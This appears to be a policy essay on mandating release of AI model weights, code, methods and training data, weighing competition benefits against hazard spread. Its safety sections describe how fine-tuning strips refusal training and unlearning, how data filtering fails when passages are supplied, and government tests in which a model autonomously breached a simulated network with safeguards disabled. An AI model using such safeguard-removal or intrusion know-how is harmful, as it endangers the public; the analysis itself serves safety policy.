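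These cases are weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent duty to release models. The seizure was a surprise, so it couldn't have reduced the research that led to the seized patents, and German companies had no reason to expect another every year. The 1956 settlement also mostly affected past inventions, because AT&T had to license its existing patents free but could charge reasonable royalties for later ones. By contrast, a developer required to release each new model would know about the duty before deciding how much to spend.

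Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a model and expects it to earn $400 million a month above running costs for eight months, until a newer one replaces it. That comes to $3.2 billion, so the model is worth building. A one-off order to release it in the ninth month costs the developer almost nothing. If the developer must publish every model at launch, and competition from hosts cuts the margin to $100 million a month, it earns $800 million and should not build the model.

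One compromise is to delay each release. With a six-month delay, the developer in the example earns $2.6 billion and still makes a profit. But if open-weight models trail by three months, competitors could already download an equally good model from someone else by the time the weights came out. With a three-month delay, the developer earns $1.7 billion and loses money. Different figures would change these results, but the conflict would remain, because competitors want the weights for the same lead that makes the model valuable to its developer.

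Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek offer some evidence against the objection, since they publish strong models and keep training new ones. They earn money by hosting their models, and customers pay them even though other companies may run the same weights. But these developers chose to publish while they were behind, when free weights were a good way to win attention and customers, and the leader has more to lose by publishing. If the accusations of large-scale distillation are right, some of these developers also depend on the leaders' spending, so a rule that slowed the leaders would slow them too.

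A court could instead let the developer charge for each new model, as AT&T was allowed to charge for its later patents. In the example, publishing at launch leaves the developer $1.2 billion short of its costs. If four licensees split that shortfall equally, each would pay $300 million per model. A large cloud company could afford that, but the contract-review company could not.

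## Released weights: how far hazardous capability spreads

An order can compensate a developer for lost profit through a licence fee, but it cannot recall weights once they are public. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down. That stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere.

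### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once. With released weights, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. The contract-review company might well stay with the old version, since it wanted the weights partly so that it could keep the model unchanged.

The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Researchers learn about some misuse from altered models that people post publicly. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The clearest harm so far comes from altered open-weight image models, which have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

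Few people have the hardware and skill to retrain a very large model, but most can download an altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts possible users into four groups, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like a developer's. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its leading models.

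An order could also expose a model that it does not mention. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos differ mainly in classifiers that run outside the weights, so publishing Fable's weights would give everyone Mythos too. Bengio and colleagues write that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release could make the developer's other models easier to attack.

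Licensing the weights to a few companies under strict security rules would avoid these problems as long as nobody leaked or stole the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and each licensee would give those attackers another target.

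### Why safeguards come off

A released model keeps its refusal training at first, but a little more training can undo it. A model gains most of its knowledge during the first and longest stage of training. Teaching it later to refuse certain requests changes when it uses that knowledge but doesn't remove it.

Researchers have tried to make this harder. Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget a subject. Circuit breaking, a related method, trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous material. Neither has proved durable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject were enough.

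Many open-weight models refuse few hazardous requests even before anyone modifies them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports on tests of 52 models. The most cautious model refused almost every question about dangerous biology, but the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of two recent open-weight models and found that their safeguards hardly interfered. The weights of a leading closed model would probably come with better refusal training, but somebody could remove it.

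### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

A more promising approach is to remove hazardous text from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats, on the theory that an attacker would find it much harder to teach a model a new subject than to revive knowledge it already had. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and compared those trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data.

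The filter has two stages. First, a text search for terms such as "pathogen" passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. This uses very little computing and clears about 92% of the documents. A small language model then classifies the rest as hazardous or ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained this model partly on examples labelled by experts. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the search had flagged, including many harmless ones, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

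O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. The questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

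O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subjects they had filtered out. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats. A licensee that fine-tuned a filtered model on contracts would therefore be unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

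But the filter fails when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find such a passage could use it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. This is less reassuring for a leading model, because it might combine dozens of papers that a novice could find but not understand.

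The experiment also doesn't show what would happen with a larger budget or a larger model. Each attack on a model took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and a serious attacker could spend far more. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study. The questions test factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

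Evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, though they suspect the details of the filter matter a lot. An October 2026 summary in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* says filtering worked well in open models of proteins, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence, because the two use much of the same knowledge. Removing everything useful to a hacker might also make a model much worse at programming.

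Filtering also helps little with an order to release an existing model, because the developer would have to train a replacement. A legislature could tell developers in advance to filter any model they will later have to release. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and let only trusted users connect the model to it. A law could likewise require developers to publish the filtered weights but not the database. The contract-review company would lose nothing under such a law, but a drug company might.

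### Testing the worst case

If safeguards won't last, a developer can instead test how dangerous the model is without them. It fine-tunes a copy to be as capable as possible at a particular kind of misuse and measures how capable it becomes. If even that version can't do much harm, it matters less that people will remove the safeguards.

To test gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of the model for misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that, by OpenAI's account, these versions did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability. Tse and colleagues describe research of this kind on biological and cyber misuse, which compares the altered model with other open and closed models to estimate the added risk. The method is sound, but its results can go out of date because better tools and training data may let people get more capability from the same weights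 a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

Later published tests have not gone as far. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in the summer of 2026. The institute made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. Selected security partners examined it first, then Z.ai widened access, including through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

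Tse and colleagues want developers to make worst-case testing a condition of every frontier open-weight release. They also argue that the same level of capability should count as more dangerous in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer can't limit who uses an open model or how. Models with tolerable risks would get a restricted or staged release, and developers would suspend the release of any model with unacceptable risks. Z.ai put its name to this even though stricter standards for open models could delay its own releases.

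The best closed models might well fail such a test. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. By contrast, gpt-oss had stayed below the lower "High" threshold even after OpenAI trained it for misuse.

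A mandate would also give a developer a reason to find its own model dangerous, since that finding could protect its profits, whereas a developer that wants to publish benefits from finding its model safe. A court should therefore not let the developer decide whether its model is too dangerous to release. An independent tester would need full access to the weights, enough computing power to fine-tune the model for misuse, and the authority to delay publication.

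### What the newest models can do

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, which had passed a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

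The results show rapid progress since the spring. The AI Security Institute's previous benchmark was an easier 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The designers had built the weaknesses that the attack exploits into the network. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack.

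| Model | Weights | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | Easier, with planted weaknesses | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Easier, with planted weaknesses | On average, stalled after about 11 of 32 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
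| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. But an order to release the weights would remove the safeguards as an obstacle, because people could run the model without OpenAI's filters and train away its refusals.

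Other tests show smaller gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation that used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Attackers already use weaker models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it did not give a typical attacker tools they couldn't get before.

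Some criminals still get access to hosted models through the resellers, which gives some support to Gomes's argument that restrictions on open weights may push people towards unsupervised channels. But the developer can still filter requests that come through a reseller and cut off the account, which it can't do with a downloaded model.

### How much risk a mandate would add

A mandate might add very little risk of the kind of attacks the NCSC described in November. Cheap open models are good enough to exploit old weaknesses in badly protected systems, and most victims could have protected themselves with ordinary security measures.

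The change would be larger for well-protected organisations. In the institute's July tests, the best open-weight model could not finish even the easier attack, while the Astra models reliably broke into a network that its designers had tried to secure. Publishing either Astra model's weights would give attackers an ability that no open-weight model had shown in the institute's published tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the December results, the NCSC said organisations needed to reassess their resilience.

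Measuring the gap in months can hide such a jump. The institute found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent leaps by closed ones. A lag of a few months may mean only a slightly lower score when progress is slow, but just after a leap it may mean that open models fail every attempt at a task on which closed models succeed every time.

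The institute describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. An order to publish weights at launch would eliminate this time. A six-month delay would preserve most of it but also remove most of the weights' value to competitors.

Running costs would not stop many attackers. The institute estimated that a full run on its easier network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for closed models. A very large model needs expensive servers, but an attacker can rent them for a few hours.

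Marginal risk can also mislead regulators who judge each release separately. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if ten releases each raise a risk by 5%, the risk rises by 63% in total. A mandate would speed this up by raising the baseline. Once the leading closed model was public, the next voluntary release of a similar model would appear to add almost no risk, however dangerous both models were.

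An order could keep the marginal risk low by covering a closed model only after an open-weight model had matched it on both general and hazardous capabilities, assessed separately. This would be much safer than publishing the weights at launch and would still give competitors another model to choose from, but it would not let them catch up with the leader.

### The July 2026 dispute

In July 2026 American companies argued publicly about restricting open weights, the opposite of an openness mandate. The dispute began after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to train Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions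 on Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Nvidia organised an open letter in response, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. It first appeared with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, and PPC Land counted 77 a few days later. Google and OpenAI also signed, which left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

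The letter argues that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and reduce dependence on single suppliers, benefits that would also support a mandate. On safety, it admits that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. It also says that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that a closed developer might miss, and that closed models are dangerous too, because criminals can break into them and a society that relies on a few of them has single points of failure.

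Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on July 27 that it had never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because those who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

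The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine or treatment would take years to develop and distribute. A software company, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, which it does not discuss.

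Even in cybersecurity, the case for giving defenders access is clearer than the case for publishing weights. Anthropic's programme for Mythos gives approved defenders a powerful model without giving it to everyone else. Weights help a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company, or a researcher who needs to examine a model's internal activations. The AI Security Institute says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. But licensing the weights to these users could meet both needs without a public release.

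Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and many of the other signatories build products on those models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warned that safety rules for open weights could protect the largest companies from competitors. These interests are a good reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right about attackers and defenders.

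Neither side proposed forcing a developer to publish its weights. The letter calls for the government to avoid premature restrictions and to invest in computing power, datasets and evaluation tools that researchers and startups can share. A mandate would go further by taking the decision to publish away from the developer, even one that had tested its model and found it too dangerous to release. A mandate could include Amodei's testing proposal and require publication only if the model passed.

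### How export rules treat weights and API access

Security rules also distinguish between sharing a model and sharing its answers. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

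The distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the model. A developer may lose control of a copy it deploys on servers in another country, but not by answering requests from servers at home. The exemption for public technology is also practical, because an export licence can do little to restrict weights that anyone can download. But American controls have not always followed this logic. In June 2026, the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to use through Anthropic's own servers.

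An openness mandate could conflict with such rules. If a European authority ordered a Chinese developer to license a restricted model to a cloud company in Frankfurt, the developer might need Beijing's permission to comply. Under the draft, it could offer the same company API access without permission.

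## Inference code, training code and training methods

An order to share code would spread hazardous capabilities more slowly than an order to release weights, because the recipient would still have to pay to train a model. It would also help fewer competitors, and the amount of help would depend on what the court meant by "the code".

### What counts as the code

Basdevant and colleagues list separate code for data processing, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference, along with supporting libraries. A competitor would care most about the difference between inference code, which runs a finished model, and training code, which makes a new one. Developers also rely on know-how that they may not have written down.

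Programmers who have a model's weights and a full description of its architecture can usually write their own inference code that produces the same outputs. In March 2023, within weeks of Meta announcing its first LLaMA model, a programmer with no role in making it, Georgi Gerganov, published llama.cpp, which ran the model on a laptop. An order for weights could therefore leave out the inference code with little loss, provided it included the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and some sample outputs for checking the new code.

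Matching the developer's speed is harder. If the developer's software generates twice as many tokens per hour on the same chips, a host without it pays twice as much in chip rental per token.

Training code includes the settings for each stage of training and the program that divides the work among thousands of chips. The settings may take up only a few pages, but a competitor without them has to find good ones by experiment. "Training code" can mean several programs. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes OLMo-core, the code that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used to train its Olmo 3 base models. OLMo-core also handled fine-tuning on example answers, but at the time it did not fully support training on preference data or reinforcement learning. A court order covering only the base model's code would leave out much of what makes a leading model good at programming.

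The know-how includes which methods failed, what to do when a training run goes wrong halfway through, and which results from small experiments also hold in large ones. Some of it is in internal documents that a court could order a developer to hand over, and some is only in employees' heads. American companies that licensed the seized German patents had a similar problem. A court could require the developer's engineers to answer licensees' questions, but it would have trouble telling whether they were holding something back.

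Anthropic evidently thinks its unpublished information would help competitors. In the autumn of 2026 it gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions don't show how much of that information concerned training methods.

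### Software that turns a model into an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. A program around the model, often called a harness, gives it a goal and a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file, the harness runs the tool and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. The harness also controls which earlier steps remain in the model's input and when a person's permission is needed. The contract-review company could use a harness to let a model look up a client's earlier contracts, compare them with a new one and draft a list of objections.

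Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. A competitor that received only the weights might therefore get much worse results than the developer gets with its own product.

A mandate on "the model" would probably not cover the harness. The EU's AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs other components, such as a user interface. On that reading, Anthropic could hand over Claude's weights and withhold all of Claude Code. To include the harness, a drafter would have to name it and also ask for the exact tool descriptions and message formats that the model learned to use in training.

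Developers also build simulated environments where agents practise. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, announced a small research agent that learned entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2 released the model, code and data, along with a framework that automatically generates search tasks and environments. An order for weights and a harness would give a competitor a working agent but not the environments needed to train a better one.

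### What it costs to turn a recipe into a model

A rough formula gives the computing needed to train a base model:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the weights, and active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. They then perform about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

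6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes 6.25 million chip-hours, or about 26 days on 10,000 chips. It costs $12.5 million at $2 per chip-hour and nearly $19 million at $3. The assumed speed is close to what Ai2 achieved with its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. By the same formula, that is about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 41% of the chip's theoretical maximum.

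Leading models probably cost much more than this. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) refers to training on hundreds of trillions of tokens. With 200 trillion tokens and everything else unchanged, the cost would rise to about $167 million.

Even that price covers only one successful run by a company that already has a working training recipe. It leaves out failed runs, the experiments that produced the recipe, post-training (everything after the base model) and staff. A competitor with the developer's training code could skip many of those experiments, which is the code's main value. It would still have to pay for the run, and for new experiments to improve the recipe.

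Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on both people and chips:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

A laboratory that matched the leader in the number and quality of its researchers, but had a tenth of the computing power for experiments, would progress about 35% as fast. This estimate depends on assumed exponents, but it illustrates why a smaller laboratory might not keep up for long even with a perfect copy of the leader's code.

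### What others have built from published code

Ai2 has published more about how it makes its models than most developers have. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced the release of the "entire model flow", which people can trace back to the training data. A year later, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced the release of five more base models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with checkpoints, training code and evaluations.

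Researchers have used these releases for work that weights alone would not have allowed. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a family of experimental language models trained on Ai2's Dolma 3 Mix data and then fine-tuned on Ai2's instruction data. The researchers' training code builds on torchtitan, another open program, and they published 386 saved training states from which anyone can resume training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses Olmo models saved after successive stages of training, which lets researchers see what each stage changed. Patel and Han used Ai2's OLMo 2 recipe in their own training experiments.

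This is good evidence that open training code helps research, but none of these projects competes with Anthropic or OpenAI. Commercial companies have made more obvious use of software that makes chips work faster. Ai2's code draws on published work on FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In February 2025 DeepSeek published several of its efficiency programs, including DeepEP, which speeds up communication between chips when a large model is split across them. The open inference programs vLLM and SGLang later added support for DeepEP, so hosts could benefit without studying DeepSeek's code.

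The contract-review company might eventually pay less for a host's service because of such software, but it would have no direct use for the training code, because it lacks the chips for a large run and doesn't need a new base model. Training code would mainly help rival laboratories and large cloud companies that already have computing power. Even they would gain little from the ordinary parts. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), which presents an open library for training small models, names several others that already offer training recipes or fine-tuning tools. An order would be useful to a rival laboratory only if it covered the methods and settings that make the largest runs work, which the developer would fight hardest to keep secret.

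### Whether training methods are becoming more valuable

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of past progress came from methods and how much from data. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

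That comparison probably understates the value of methods for large models. The biggest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, about 900,000 times fewer than the $12.5 million run. Patel and Han think better methods helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept those runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a method saves 10% in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that can afford only small runs might test such a method and wrongly reject it, so a rival that could afford large runs would benefit from knowing what worked for the leader.

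More recently, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well 13 of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 predict unseen text from the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token, so a lower score is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", even though they reveal only the results and not the methods.

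Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new rate.

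OpenAI's training methods may have improved quickly, or it may simply have used more computing power. The chart cannot separate the two, and Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against the computing power used for each model. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research with plenty of spare computing power. This seems plausible, and it would make the recent rate a poor predictor of future progress. But it would also mean that OpenAI's unpublished solution was very valuable to any rival stuck on the same problem.

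Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the measurements used a small test set and that a change of tokenizer may have affected the scores. It also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. So most of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training.

Pretraining loss does not measure those stages, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that open-weight reasoning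 models whose base models have the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Some of that improvement comes from extra computing and data rather than better methods.

It is therefore reasonable to infer that the leading developers' methods are worth more to rivals now than they were in 2024 or 2025, but none of this evidence shows how much a method is worth or what a competitor would do with it. If the inference is right, an order to disclose methods would help well-funded competitors more than it would have two years ago, and would do more to discourage the developer from paying for research. Judge Mehta's order against Google avoided this problem by exempting algorithms.

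### How far the danger would spread

Training code gives no immediate hazardous capability to someone without the computing power to use it. A criminal can rent a server for a few hours to run a released model, but would need millions of dollars' worth of chip time to train a new model with released code. Even if a published method halved the cost of the training run in the example, from $12.5 million to $6.25 million, nearly all individuals would still be unable to afford it.

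A state or large company could benefit much more. Halving the computing power needed for a training run has the same effect as doubling the number of chips available. An order to publish methods could therefore weaken the chip export controls that Amodei wants to tighten. The published methods could also improve every later model the recipients train, whereas released weights soon fall behind newer ones.

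Code can be more dangerous when it is combined with other artifacts. Seger and colleagues recommend that standards for releasing components account for the risks of different combinations. Tools for ordinary fine-tuning are already public, so releasing them with the weights would change little. The developer's reinforcement-learning code and practice environments could matter more, because an attacker with the weights might adapt them to train the model for hacking. A court that had already ordered a developer to release weights should therefore reassess the code before adding it to the order.

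A method cannot be withdrawn once it is published. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that methods a company has discovered but not yet used "can be leaked or stolen, accelerating other actors". Licensing the methods to a few approved laboratories would slow their spread, but the limits would be hard to enforce. A model's answers may reveal that its host is running stolen weights, but a stolen method is harder to detect because the laboratory using it trains in private and ends up with a different model. Engineers at a licensed laboratory would also remember the method after the licence ended.

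Delaying disclosure would probably work better for methods than for weights. A method can remain useful for years. FlashAttention first appeared in 2022, and Ai2 was still using later work on it in 2025. A developer that had to disclose its methods 18 months after using them could profit from several models first, and rivals might still learn something useful. During the delay, an independent reviewer could look for methods that would make hazardous capabilities much cheaper to build and keep those out of the disclosure.

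## Training data, from public summaries to full datasets

A rival laboratory with the leading developer's code and methods still needs data to train on. An order could require the developer to publish a brief summary of its training data, a description detailed enough for others to assemble a similar dataset, or the datasets themselves. California and the European Union already require a summary. The Open Source AI Definition is the best-known standard for the detailed description.

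### What the Open Source AI Definition demands

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of the AI definition in October 2024. An AI system qualifies only if its terms give everyone four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without modifications. Because people need the system's parts to use these freedoms, the developer must also provide three elements on terms that the Initiative approves:

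- data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system"
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the training settings and the code that processed and filtered the data
- the parameters, such as the weights

A developer can call its weights "open source weights" only if it also releases the data information and code used to produce them.

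Data information has three parts. The developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available training data and say where to get it. It must do the same for training data available from third parties, including data they charge for.

The Definition requires only descriptions and lists of the training data, though people often misread it as a duty to hand over the data. A developer that trained on Common Crawl can name the archive and say where to download it without supplying a copy. Training slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source software, nevertheless describe the requirement as a complete list of the data "and the actual dataset, when allowed". The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*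 encourages this reading by stating that open training data "must be shared". An order that borrowed the Definition would need to specify whether it also covered the datasets, or the parties would soon return to court over that question.

The FAQ sorts training data into four types by what the law lets people do with it. Open data is free to copy, change and pass on. Anyone can inspect public data, but it may disappear from the web. Obtainable data is available from a third party, possibly for a fee. Unshareable data, such as patient records, has to stay with whoever holds it. A model trained on unshareable data can still be open source if the developer describes the data in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

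That solution works for a large hospital but not for a startup with no patients. The startup could know exactly what the data looked like and still be unable to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative doesn't review individual AI systems, so a mandate based on its Definition would also need an authority to decide whether a description was good enough.

### The dispute over the data itself

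Advocates of open data and some open-source developers wanted the Open Source AI Definition to require the release of training datasets. According to *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), by the European research group Open Future, these critics see the missing requirement as a form of openwashing, a claim to openness that a product doesn't deserve. They fear companies will conclude that a model can be open while its data stays closed. They also think a stricter rule would have encouraged more developers to share data. Open Future considers datasets the part of an AI system most like source code, and would have reserved the term "open source" for systems whose data is also open.

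The Open Source Initiative replies that training data doesn't play the role of source code. Programmers write source code and can reliably rebuild a program from it, but a model's behaviour emerges from training, which even its developer may struggle to repeat. Volunteers who examined existing systems for the Initiative judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a model than the data. The Initiative also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Open Future agrees that open data alone isn't enough to train a large model well.

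Evidence on how people use open-weight models supports the Initiative's position on modification. Most derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models are small adapters, and their makers didn't need Qwen's training data. The critics have a better case on the freedom to study a system. A researcher who wants to know whether a model solved a test or memorised the answers needs to search the training data, not just read a description of it.

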